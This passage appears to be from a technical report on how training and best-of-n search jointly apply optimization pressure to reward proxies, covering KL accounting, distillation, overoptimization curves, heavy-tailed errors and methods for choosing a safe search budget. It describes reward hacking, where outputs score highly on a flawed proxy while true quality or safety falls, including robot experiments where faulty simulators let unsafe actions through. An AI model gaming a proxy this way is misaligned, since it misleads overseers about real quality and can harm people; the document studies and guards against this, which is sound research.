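KL divergences still do not add. The best-of-n formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64, which sum to 5.01, but it gives 5.93 for n = 16 × 64 = 1,024. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is an exact solution to training with a KL penalty if the reward is the logarithm of an output's rank u and β is 1/(n − 1). For n = 16, 1/β is 15. The average of ln u is −1/16 for the distilled policy and −1/1,024 after the search, so the extra term is 15 × (1/16 − 1/1,024) = 0.92 nats, which is the difference between 5.93 and 5.01.

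The derivation assumes perfect distillation and a scorer that always gives the same output the same score. It also assumes that ties and repeated outputs are rare, the two conditions that Beirami and colleagues examined for the formula.

Suppose that base scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that training raises their average by 3 without changing their spread. This takes 3²/2 = 4.5 nats. Best-of-100 from the trained policy raises the average by another 2.51, for a total gain of 5.51. Getting the same gain from the base policy would take about 32 million draws. Multiplying sample counts greatly underestimates this number. Best-of-440 from the base policy matches the gain of 3 from training, but best-of-44,000 (440 × 100) gains only 4.20.

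Multiplication fails here because the trained policy produces very high scores far more often than best-of-440, although their averages are equal. About 16% of the trained policy's outputs score above 4, compared with 1.4% for best-of-440, so a search on the trained policy starts with many more excellent candidates. The same effect appears in the KL figures. Training contributes 4.5 nats and the search 3.6, but an extra term of 3 × 2.51 = 7.5 brings the total to 15.6 nats.

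Search adds less when training also narrows the spread of scores. If training raises the average by 3 and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.3, best-of-100 adds only 0.3 × 2.51 = 0.75. The base policy could reach the same 3.75 with about 6,700 draws, far fewer than multiplication would give. The KL total is also slightly smaller than the sum of its parts, because training raises the probability of scores near 3.3 by the largest factor, and search picks outputs with higher scores, whose probability training raised by less.

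| Training | Search | Selection ratio by multiplying | Actual selection ratio | Sum of the two KLs (nats) | Actual KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16, distilled | Best-of-64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Average +3, spread 1 | Best-of-100 | 44,000 | 32 million | 8.1 | 15.6 |
| Average +3, spread 0.3 | Best-of-100 | 44,000 | 6,700 | 8.9 | 8.6 |

The KL figures in the two rows with normal scores assume that training changes how often each score occurs but not which outputs appear at a given score. If training changed the outputs at a given score as well, the KL would be higher.

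With these numbers, multiplication happens to be right when training leaves a spread of about 0.48. An analyst who knows only the training gain and the number of draws can therefore be wrong by a factor of several hundred in one direction or about seven in the other. The analyst also needs to know the upper tail of the trained policy's scores. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, assume that this tail is normal. Earlier measurements on several pairs of policies and reward models supported that assumption. Under it, the average score of best-of-n depends only on n and on the mean and spread of the top-scoring outputs, so a modest sample can predict the result of a much larger search, but the prediction would fail if the tail were heavy.

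### What training does to the spread

*WebGPT* (2021) was an early attempt by OpenAI to combine training and search. Compared with single answers from the starting policy, human judges preferred that policy's best-of-64 answers 68% of the time and single answers from the reinforcement learning policy 58% of the time. Applying the search to the reinforcement learning policy gave little benefit over applying it to the starting policy, so the paper left reinforcement learning out of its main evaluations.

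They suggested two explanations. Training and search used the same reward model, so the combination may have overoptimized it. Reinforcement learning also made the policy's outputs less varied, which left the search less to choose from. The explanations imply different counts. Overoptimization would mean that the combined system's proxy score kept rising and the selection ratio was large, whereas outputs that were too similar would mean that the score hardly rose and the ratio was small. Human preferences measure only quality, so telling the two apart would require comparing the reward model's scores for the combined system with those for search alone.

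Later experiments with automatic checkers measured the spread more directly. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. On held-out CodeContests problems, the chance that a single program passed all the tests rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance of at least one such success in 128 programs fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The same happened on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark. The model had become more confident, and it almost never wrote some correct programs that it used to write occasionally.

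The share of tests passed by the best program shows the same pattern and can be converted into selection ratios. After one pass through the training data, the average score of a single program rose from 0.317 to 0.397, but the best-of-128 score fell from 0.710 to 0.688. The combined system's selection ratio on these problems was therefore below the 128 that search alone gives from the starting checkpoint. Training reduced the spread of scores, and this outweighed the gain in the average. In the worked case with a spread of 0.3, training still helped, with best-of-100 reaching 3.75 from the trained policy and 2.51 from the base policy.

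Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured the share of problems where at least one of k answers passes the checker. Trained models did better at k = 1, but their base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

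A mathematics checker compares only final answers, so lucky guesses could have inflated the base model's results at large k. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model did for 23 of 25, so guessing does not explain the crossover on GSM8K.

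Averages over a benchmark can hide how this happens. Take two problems that a base policy solves 30% and 2% of the time, and suppose training changes these rates to 80% and 0%. The average for a single attempt rises from 16% to 40%. With 100 attempts each, the base policy solves both problems about 87% of the time, while the trained policy always misses the second one. Yue and colleagues found this kind of shift, with training leaving more problems with pass rates near 100% but also more with a pass rate of zero. Selection ratios should therefore be computed for each prompt before averaging.

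Simple adjustments did not restore the lost answers. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, and it still solved fewer problems at large k. Adding a small KL penalty during training left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made the results at k = 128 much worse. Sampling 32 answers per training problem instead of 8 helped slightly.

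We don't know how far these results extend, because the models had at most 32 billion parameters, the training methods date from early 2025 or before, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually surpass the base model. Bagirov and colleagues report a partial exception in their appendix. Four passes through the data, with three rounds of updates on each batch of programs, raised the best-of-128 score on LiveCodeBench from 0.598 to 0.627, but the CodeContests score stayed just below the starting checkpoint's. This kind of training often narrows the spread of outputs, but an analyst has to sample the trained policy to check.

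### Training that anticipates the search

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score of a single output. Much of that training is wasted if users always take the best of many outputs. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, give the example of a model that already solves a problem half the time, where raising the rate to 90% makes almost no difference to a user who draws 100 answers. They treat inference-time search as an operation that turns the policy's probabilities into the probabilities of the final output, and weight each training example by how much a small change in the policy would improve that final output.

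If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the user will make N attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The weight in reinforcement learning is the slope of this expression with respect to p, N(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. For N = 100, the weight is about 37 when p is 1% and practically zero when p is 50%, so training concentrates on the problems that the search would still miss. For best-of-N with a graded score, the weight is N·Fᴺ⁻¹, where F is the share of outputs that score lower. Best-of-N multiplies an output's probability by the same factor.

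In a supervised test of this weighting, a 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on competition mathematics. Weighting for 64 attempts lowered single-attempt accuracy from 15.8% to 13.5%, but raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 59.8% to 67.6%. With reinforcement learning weighted for 16 attempts, the model solved 40.0% of the problems within 32 attempts, compared with 35.8% after standard training.

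Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, proved a more general result. For any known search procedure, the best policy is the solution to ordinary training with a KL penalty on a transformed reward. An output's transformed reward is the amount by which the system's win rate after the search would rise if the policy made that output slightly more likely. Computing this exactly is impractical for a language model, so their method replaces each raw score with the share of base outputs it beats, then applies a curve chosen for the search. This improved win rates after the search by up to 3–8% over other training methods. They also used the method against attackers who resample a model until it gives a harmful answer, by training for the worst of N outputs instead of the best.

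Bagirov and colleagues address lost diversity with max@k optimization, which follows the same principle. It rewards each sampled program according to the best scores in the groups of k that include it, so a program can be rewarded for being in a strong group even if it isn't the best one there. Their version also corrects for programs sampled from a slightly older policy. After this training, the best of 128 programs on CodeContests scored 0.718, higher than with either the starting checkpoint or ordinary reinforcement learning. A single program scored 0.370, a smaller gain than ordinary reinforcement learning gave. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the best-of-128 score rose from 0.619 to 0.710.

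Training a policy for a large search would normally require sampling as many outputs per prompt as the search does. Li and colleagues avoid this by fitting the upper tail to a small group of outputs and extrapolating from it. A developer can thus prepare a policy for searches much larger than any in the training log.

All of these methods preserve or widen the upper tail, which moves a system away from the narrow case in the table and towards the one where best-of-100 was worth far more than its number of draws suggests. That is their purpose, and it is an improvement when the checker is reliable, but with a flawed proxy the same search puts more pressure on the flaws. The usual safeguard, a KL penalty, doesn't limit this added pressure. Both Balashankar and colleagues and Li and colleagues apply it to the trained policy before the search, so it limits KL(p₁‖p₀) but leaves the divergence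 of the final outputs free to grow. Balashankar and colleagues justify the penalty as a way to keep the starting model's abilities, and its placement makes sense for that purpose. To limit total pressure, it would have to apply to q.

### Distilling search into weights

A developer can also distill search into the policy by running a search, keeping its outputs and training the model to produce them directly. Expert iteration repeats this, using each trained model to run the next search. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) describes a version for control tasks. For each decision, the system draws 100 candidate actions, simulates the first 20 time steps of each and discards those that fail. It ranks the rest by the simulated reward plus a value network's estimate of later reward. Each iteration collects demonstrations from 1,000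 new problems and trains both the policy and the value network on them.

Search can still improve results after distillation. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026), a robot policy without search succeeded in 13.3% of held-out tests at the start, 20.0% after one round of distillation and 46.7% after two. Guidance from a learned value function at run time improved the results at every stage. With the policy from the first round held fixed, replacing the first round's value function with the second round's raised success from 40.0% to 66.7%. When the scorer improves between rounds, as the value function did here, the analyst can't multiply the rounds' selection ratios, because each ratio refers to a different proxy. The analyst has to compare the final outputs with the base policy's under one fixed scorer.

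Repeated distillation can also make a large amount of selection look small. Sessa and colleagues point out that repeatedly distilling best-of-2 from the latest policy is equivalent to best-of-n with n doubling each round. Ten perfect rounds amount to best-of-1,024, although each round copies a choice between only two outputs. They designed the method partly because n is hard to set in advance, and they warn that too large an n will cause overoptimization. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) says repetition is appealing because one round can only make the policy as good as best-of-n from the previous policy. As an alternative, it describes keeping the search at inference and training the policy to supply good candidates.

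Distillation is imperfect in practice, so the pressure in the weights has to be measured from the student's scores rather than inferred from the number of draws behind the training data. When Sessa and colleagues distilled best-of-8 on a summarization task, training only to imitate the best samples raised the outputs' reward ranks less than methods that also pulled the policy's own samples towards the best-of-8 distribution.

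Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification has a similar loop with a different kind of search. In the amplification step, several copies of a model work on parts of a question and combine their answers. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the combined answer by itself. If no scorer chooses among outputs, amplification puts no pressure on a proxy, however much compute it uses or however much the answers improve. The system does put pressure on a proxy if it picks among candidate answers by score, or if the distillation step trains against a reward model.

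If a developer distils best-of-16 perfectly, the same 4 bits appear both in the log of the search that generated the data and in a comparison of the trained weights with the starting checkpoint. Adding both to the 6 bits from best-of-64 at deployment gives 14 bits, when the total should be 10. An analyst who instead uses the distilled checkpoint as the base policy gets only 6 bits, because this leaves out the distilled search. The analyst can avoid both errors by using the checkpoint from before the first search as the base policy and measuring only the final outputs against it. Searches used only to produce training data then don't need to be counted separately.

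Compute has to be counted differently from optimization pressure. A compute total includes both the search that produced the training data and the search at deployment, because both used FLOP, regardless of how sampling done during training enters a given law. After best-of-16 is distilled into the model, a single sample reflects the same optimization pressure as best-of-16 but uses roughly a sixteenth of the inference compute.

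Distillation complicates the choice of base. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a version trained on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning, the distilled model solved more problems than its base at every k they tested. A selection ratio measured against the smaller model's original checkpoint would combine abilities copied from the teacher with whatever selection the teacher's developer had applied. Separating the two would require the teacher's own base policy.

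### Different proxies for training and search

The formula for the combined divergence also holds when the search uses a different score from the one used in training. The reward r in the extra term is always the training proxy, so the term depends on how much the search raises that proxy as a side effect. If the search leaves the proxy's average unchanged, the extra term is zero and the combined divergence is the sum of the two KL divergences.

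Two useful proxies will normally be correlated, since both track quality. Suppose each equals true quality plus its own error, where quality and the two errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. The correlation between the proxies is then 0.5. As before, training raises the training proxy by three standard deviations without changing the spread. The search then picks the best of 100 samples by the search proxy. The search raises the search proxy by 2.51 standard deviations and the training proxy by 1.25, on average. All of the 1.25 comes from better quality, because the search doesn't change the average error in the training proxy.

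For the training proxy, the total is 4.25 standard deviations, which the base policy would need about 55,000 draws to match. If the search had reused the training proxy, it would have needed 32 million. The gain in true quality is the same either way, because selection never lowers quality in this simple model. A separate proxy helps when errors are of the more dangerous kind. If training has taught a policy to write overlong answers because its reward model gives them higher scores, a search with the same reward model will pick the longest ones. Searching with a scorer that ignores length avoids this and may undo some of the damage. The second scorer also has flaws, so the pressure on it needs to be counted separately.

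Independent errors are hard to obtain because reward models often share training data, annotators and a parent model, which makes them likely to share mistakes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reviews attempts to combine several reward models and reports that these ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward flaws but don't eliminate it. For WebGPT, OpenAI trained a second "validation" reward model on a separate portion of the comparisons. *WebGPT* reports that this model's scores predicted human preferences well for best-of-n, but not for policies optimized by reinforcement learning. Separate data was therefore not enough to make the second model reliable on everything that optimizing against the first could produce.

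An analyst can check whether the training and search proxies share errors by scoring the search outputs with the training proxy and with an independent measure of quality. If the search raises the training proxy's score by more than the improvement in quality explains, the two proxies share a flaw, and the search has added to the pressure on it.

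## Finding the point where more pressure does harm

Suppose that best-of-n from some base policy follows the form that Gao and colleagues fitted, with a true score of d(α − βd), and that the true score peaks at n = 100. The base policy here is the checkpoint before any optimization against the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from that checkpoint, and the true score is the gain over it. At n = 100, d is 1.90. Elsewhere on the curve, the true score as a share of its peak is

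1 − (1 − d/1.90)²

One team now distils best-of-64 into the weights. For n = 64, d is 1.78, so the new checkpoint reaches 99.6% of the peak true score. A second team has tested best-of-64 as a wrapper around the old checkpoint and got the same result. Each team has checked its own stage and stayed below 100 draws. But when the wrapper runs on the new checkpoint, the selection ratios multiply, making the final output equivalent to best-of-4,096 from the base policy. The true score drops to 82% of its peak, while the proxy score reaches a new high.

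| Stages of best-of-64 | Equivalent n | KL in nats | d | True gain as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 4,096 | 7.32 | 2.71 | 82% |
| 3 | 262,144 | 11.48 | 3.39 | 39% |
| 4 | 16.8 million | 15.64 | 3.95 | −17% |

The wrapper makes 64 draws per request on either checkpoint, so its sample count doesn't reveal the problem. Testing the wrapper on the new checkpoint would have. On that checkpoint, two draws amount to best-of-128 and bring the true score to 99.9% of its peak, but three or more draws do worse than no search.

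### The shape of the curve

The example assumes a smooth curve with one peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that the curve must have roughly this shape. It describes each output by its proxy rank u, the share of base outputs with a lower proxy score, and treats the true score as a function of u. The theorem covers searches with a single setting, such as n. As that setting rises, the average true score either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once.

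The theorem has three main assumptions. First, raising the setting must always make a higher-ranked output more likely relative to a lower-ranked one. Second, the relative change in an output's probability must increase smoothly with its rank. Best-of-n meets both conditions because it multiplies probabilities by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Third, the true score must be bounded and never negative. Any score on a fixed scale can meet this condition if a constant is added to it.

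That last assumption is too weak. Suppose an output has a true score of 1 if its proxy rank is below 0.5 or between 0.9 and 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The average true score of best-of-n is then 0.5ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ. It falls from 0.60 at n = 1 to 0.39 at n = 3, rises to 0.95 at n = 45 and falls again to 0.37 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof uses a classical result about how often an average can change sign. That result requires a fixed function, but the function in the proof changes with n.

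For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true score changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises. A reward model that ranks ordinary outputs sensibly and fails only on the most extreme ones meets this condition. One with several separate flaws may not, so a developer who sees the true score fall between n = 1 and n = 3 can't conclude that every larger search is harmful.

If the true score changes direction at most once as n grows, it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (which Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking), or fall and then rise (which they call reward grokking). They sort cases by whether the true score rises or falls with proxy rank at the bottom and at the top of the ranking. The trend at the top determines what happens at very large n, but the trend at the bottom is a poor guide to how the curve starts, because a single draw is already equally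 likely to come from any rank. A more direct test of the start is whether true score and proxy rank are positively correlated across the base policy's outputs. Best-of-2 beats a single draw exactly when they are, because its gain is twice their covariance.

To locate the turning point, Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. The analyst converts the proxy scores to ranks, writes r(u) for the true score at rank u, and solves for n in

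∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n), roughly the top 1/n of outputs, and negative for ranks below it. Raising n therefore moves probability from the rest of the outputs into that top slice. At the solution, the true score gained in the slice equals the true score lost below it.

Their toy example has a true score proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which is highest at rank u = 0.92. On a scale where the best possible output scores 1, a single draw averages 0.19, best-of-12 and best-of-13 tie at 0.68, and best-of-80 drops to 0.32. The equation puts the peak at n = √156, about 12.5. When the curve has several turning points, the equation has several solutions, so plotting the whole curve is safer than accepting the first root.

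Two other methods allow finer control. Soft best-of-n, the random choice weighted by score, can reduce the pressure without reducing the number of draws. For a fixed n, HedgeTune looks for the strength at which slightly more emphasis on the score would neither raise nor lower the true score. The single-turning-point theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson makes one draw plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra draws, with mean μ, and keeps the best. At μ = 0.5, it makes only one draw for 61% of requests, so it can apply less pressure than best-of-2.

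Best-of-Poisson also comes within 0.007 nats of the smallest KL divergence any policy could have with the same average proxy rank. The policy with that divergence is the exact solution to training on the rank with a KL penalty. A developer can therefore vary μ to preview how training at different penalty strengths would affect the true score, if training would come close to that solution.

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and made the proxy rank the best ones in reverse. With the top 5% reversed, a tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on preference labels from a larger one, as Coste and colleagues had done. When the true score rose and then fell under best-of-n, tuned soft selection kept it at its peak. When a small model's scores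 conflicted with the larger one's from the start, the best setting was to ignore the small model's scores.

### Errors in the tail

Large searches return outputs with very high proxy scores, so where the peak falls depends on why those outputs score so highly. In the earlier example, where quality and error were both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score raised expected quality by half a point. The result changes if quality is still normal with a standard deviation of 1 but the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. Expected quality is then 1.0 at a proxy score of 3, 0.4 at 10, and 0.04 at 100.

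This happens because an error of 10 is rare, but a quality of 10 is practically impossible. Nearly every extreme score therefore comes from an extreme error, which carries no information about quality. As selection gets harder, it eventually becomes random with respect to quality, and the true score returns to the base policy's level.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso's result about training with a KL penalty has a similar cause. A policy can copy the base policy except that, with a small probability w, it produces an output with a proxy score above a threshold t. If base outputs exceed t with probability p, this policy's KL divergence is at most w·ln(1/p), and it raises the average proxy score by roughly w·t or more. Under a normal distribution, ln(1/p) grows like t²/2, so for a fixed KL budget, w must shrink so quickly as t rises that w·t goes to zero. Under a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more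 slowly than t, and w·t can grow without limit.

With the Student's t error and a budget of 0.1 nats, a threshold of 1,000 allows w = 0.5% and a proxy gain of about 5. A threshold of one million allows w = 0.24% and a gain of about 2,400. In both cases, more than 99% of the outputs are what the base policy would have written, so the true score hardly changes.

Zhang and colleagues bound the gain in proxy score from best-of-n, which limits how much any output's probability can increase. The bound is a constant times a power of ln n, and the power is larger for heavier tails. They also ran training experiments in which they raised a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10, which keeps their order but stretches the extremes. Under a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's score then no longer rose consistently with the stretched score. The two scores tracked each other more closely under penalties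 based on higher-order Rényi divergence. They had to create the heavy tails artificially because common reward models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

Light tails do not guarantee safety either. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds when the top-scoring correct answer beats the top-scoring incorrect one. If the scores within each group are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest score in a group grows roughly as μ + σ√(2 ln n). The means therefore decide small searches and the spreads decide large ones. When correct answers (c) have the higher mean but wrong answers (w) have the wider spread, the two maxima meet at about

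n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Beyond this point wrong answers win more and more often, and accuracy eventually falls to zero. This is worse than in the Student's t example, where the true score only returned to its starting level, because here the size of the errors depends on whether the answer is wrong. If the means differ by 1, the crossover comes at 23 draws when the spreads differ by 0.4, about 260 when they differ by 0.3, and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2. A small error in estimating the spreads can therefore change the predicted limit by orders of magnitude. The formula also gives the point where the maxima meet, which may not be exactly where accuracy peaks.

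The same analysis shows that a heavy tail can be harmless. If the extreme scores belong mostly to correct answers, more sampling keeps helping, so the overall distribution of scores isn't enough to tell whether more sampling will do harm. Yano and colleagues examined 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs from mathematics and programming benchmarks. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of the problem instances, but incorrect answers often had the larger variance, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall as sampling increases.

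### Experiments in which search did harm

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, March 2026) tested beam search on 5,975 reasoning questions from ten subjects. At beam width k, the search extended each of k partial solutions in k ways and kept the k best of the k² candidates. It scored candidates using either the model's own confidence in its text, which needs no extra training, or a reward model trained to judge individual reasoning steps.

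| Model | Own confidence, width 1 → 4 | Trained step scorer, width 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

The two searches generated the same number of candidates at each step, and whether the extra work helped depended only on the scorer. The standard errors at width 4 range from 1.3 to 3.7 points, so the individual changes are uncertain, but the contrast between the scorers is the same in all three models. Width 4 took about a week on one A100 chip per subject and repetition, and the researchers did not test larger widths, so we don't know at what width the trained scorer would stop helping.

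Dalal and colleagues explain the losses with a formula for the largest useful pool of candidates, n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), where Δ is the quality gap between a correct candidate and the incorrect ones, and σ is the scorer's noise. The limit is about 8 candidates when Δ is twice σ, and about 91 when it is three times σ. The limit exists because noise raises the highest score among n wrong candidates by roughly σ√(2 ln n), but on average does not raise the score of a single correct candidate.

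This derivation assumes that a larger pool contains more wrong candidates but still only one correct one. If the share of correct candidates stays constant, correct ones get a similar bonus, and according to Yano and colleagues' analysis, accuracy rises with n when the noise is equal for correct and wrong candidates. Even with a single correct candidate, choosing by score beats choosing at random from the same pool. The formula therefore estimates when a wrong candidate is likely to outscore the right one, not when searching becomes worse than not searching. The falls for Llama and Mistral suggest a different fault, such as a scorer that systematically favours fluent but wrong steps.

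In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (November 2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues controlled the scorer's errors in an experiment with simulated robots. They used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A physics simulator predicted the result of each one, and the system carried out the sequence with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers left the environment unchanged and put errors only into the predicting simulator, either by adding noise of 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

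In one group of human-safety tasks where the simulated arm responded too strongly, the share of episodes completed safely fell from 82% to 70% as N rose from 30 to 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. But over all 60 cases and all three kinds of error, safe completion rose from 43.8% at N = 1 to 47.0% at N = 75, and violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. Search with an accurate simulator reached 49.8% safe completion and 4.5% violations. On average, then, the errors removed much of the benefit of search but did not reverse it.

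The researchers chose the declining group after seeing the results, and each of its percentages comes from 50 episodes. With 18 repetitions per task instead of 10, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%. But the average proxy score also fell in this group, so it is not a clean case of overoptimization. Obstacle-avoidance tasks with noisy positions provide a clearer one. Between N = 30 and N = 75, the proxy score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the score from the accurate simulator fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completion from 32% to 20%.

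Khattar and colleagues also examined individual decisions with noisy positions, using a rule that discarded every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The number of unsafe actions that got through still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A larger pool contains more dangerous actions that the faulty simulator predicts to be safe, and no filter based on those predictions can remove them.

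Softer selection helped somewhat. Moderate settings raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for the arm that responded too weakly in the simulator, and from 47.8% to 52.2% for the one that responded too strongly. With noisy positions, the best result was 45.8%, up from 44.5%. Very soft selection lost most of the gain from searching. The number of candidates was always 75, so these differences came from the pressure on the score, not from the compute used to generate candidates. Refitting the weights on safety and progress improved the human-safety group but lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% across the cases with the weakly responding arm.

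### Choosing n from true outcomes

A developer often has true outcomes for only a few outputs, such as one user verdict for each logged answer. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) shows how to choose n from such logs. The method weights each logged outcome by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of fresh samples that the proxy scores below the logged answer. This gives an estimate of the average outcome best-of-n would have produced, and the developer doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. Adding predicted outcomes can reduce the noise, and a correction based on the logged outcomes keeps the estimate right on average even if the predictions are poor.

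The correction matters most for large searches. In a synthetic test with misleading predictions, an estimate that used them without correction was off by 0.05 at n = 8 and by 0.37 at n = 256, and its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. The corrected estimate was off by 0.003 or less, and its intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time. But its interval was almost nine times as wide at n = 256 as at n = 8, because most logged answers rank too low to provide information about a large search. Based on the weights alone, 1,000 logged answers are worth about 230 direct observations of best-of-8, but only about 8 of best-of-256.

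Schweisthal and colleagues therefore propose a cautious rule. For each candidate budget, they compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw, adjusted for comparing several budgets. They choose the budget with the highest bound, or a single draw if no bound is above zero. They tested the rule on GSM8K with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model whose scores kept rising with more draws while accuracy peaked and then fell. For Qwen3.5-4B, always using 256 draws or trusting predicted outcomes often gave worse answers than a single draw. The cautious rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the budget with the highest estimate.

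### A procedure for setting the search budget

The following steps combine these methods with a count of the pressure from training.

1. Choose a judge that is closer to the true objective than the proxy, such as a hidden test suite, a much larger reward model or a panel of experts. Keep it out of training, search and the choice of checkpoints.
2. After the last training run, draw N outputs per prompt from the final checkpoint, using the same system prompt and temperature that users will get. Score them with both the proxy and the judge.
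3. Sort each prompt's outputs by proxy score and compute the judge's average score for best-of-n at every n up to N, with the same weights as in the estimate of the proxy curve.
4. Convert each n into a selection ratio counted from the checkpoint before training, and plot the judge's average score against it. Add single draws from earlier training checkpoints to the same plot.
5. Choose a budget with the cautious rule, and confirm it on prompts that played no part in the choice.
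6. Repeat the measurement after any change to the weights, the system prompt or the scorer.

The test for the right search budget has to come after the last training run, because more training can make a budget found earlier too large. In the opening example, the right budget was 100 draws before distillation and two afterwards. If the judge's score had already begun to fall between training checkpoints, the remedy may be an earlier checkpoint or a better reward model, since a smaller search can't undo the effects of training.

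The combined plot helps explain a decline, but the developer should set the search budget from the final checkpoint's own curve. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n can produce different true scores at the same proxy score, so points from training and search may not fall on one line. If training and search used different proxies, each needs its own plot. For beam search or an agent loop, the weights in step 3 don't apply, so the developer has to run the search at several budgets and have the judge score the results.

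When the estimates are close, the smaller budget is usually better. The curve in the opening example is nearly flat around its peak, so best-of-50 keeps 99% of the peak gain with half as many samples as the peak. Best-of-1,000 takes ten times as many samples as the peak and keeps 92% of the gain.

An average can also hide harm to some users, as the robot results show. Developers can plot separate curves for groups of tasks they define before looking at the data, and set a lower budget wherever failures are dangerous. They can also check the chosen budget on fresh prompts, because picking the best of 20 budgets by the judge's score favours budgets whose outputs the judge happened to overrate.

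### When no better judge exists

Without a better judge, the procedure fails at step 3, because the proxy score rises both before and after the peak. Another imperfect scorer can put the peak far from its true location. Suppose that in the opening example the judge shares some of the proxy's flaws and detects only half of the damage, so that β appears half as large. The apparent peak then moves to twice the distance, which takes about 5 million draws to reach instead of 100, and the real gain over the base policy there is zero.

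The proxy's own scores can help show when more pressure will do harm. When Dalal and colleagues selected beams by the model's own confidence, the top two candidates differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of selections in one test subject, which suggests the scorer could barely tell them apart. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores for each problem and treat the higher-scoring cluster as the correct answers. If the lower cluster has the wider spread, they stop sampling at the estimated crossover. On datasets where more sampling lowered accuracy, this rule beat ordinary best-of-n with fewer samples.

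But the rule assumes that the proxy is right on average. If the wrong answers form the higher-scoring cluster, the rule may stop the search just before accuracy would have recovered, or let it continue while accuracy falls. Small score margins have a similar limitation, since a scorer can rate a wrong answer well above the right one. Safety predictions had the same problem in the robot experiment, where the most harmful choices were the ones that looked safe.

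Better evidence usually takes more effort to collect. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 checkers for robot behaviour and found that those needing the fewest resources and least effort to consult tend to be the least credible. Human verdicts are the closest to the intended task but the slowest to gather. A developer who can't collect enough of them to trace a whole curve can still test one or two budgets. About 400 comparisons between searched and single answers measure a win rate to within 5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large loss but not to find the exact peak.

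For some outputs, such as a long technical argument or a plan whose effects take years to appear, even experts may be unable to tell which of two is better. A developer can then set a provisional ceiling at the highest selection ratio where a trusted judge confirmed a gain on similar tasks. Every further training run against the same proxy counts toward that ceiling and leaves less room for search.

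## Converting inference compute into training compute

A ceiling on the selection ratio limits the pressure on a proxy, but two systems below the same ceiling can differ greatly in capability. Most attempts to regulate capability measure it by training compute. Researchers have therefore tried to express inference compute in the same terms, by estimating how much extra training would improve a model as much as a given amount of search.

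### Counting the FLOP

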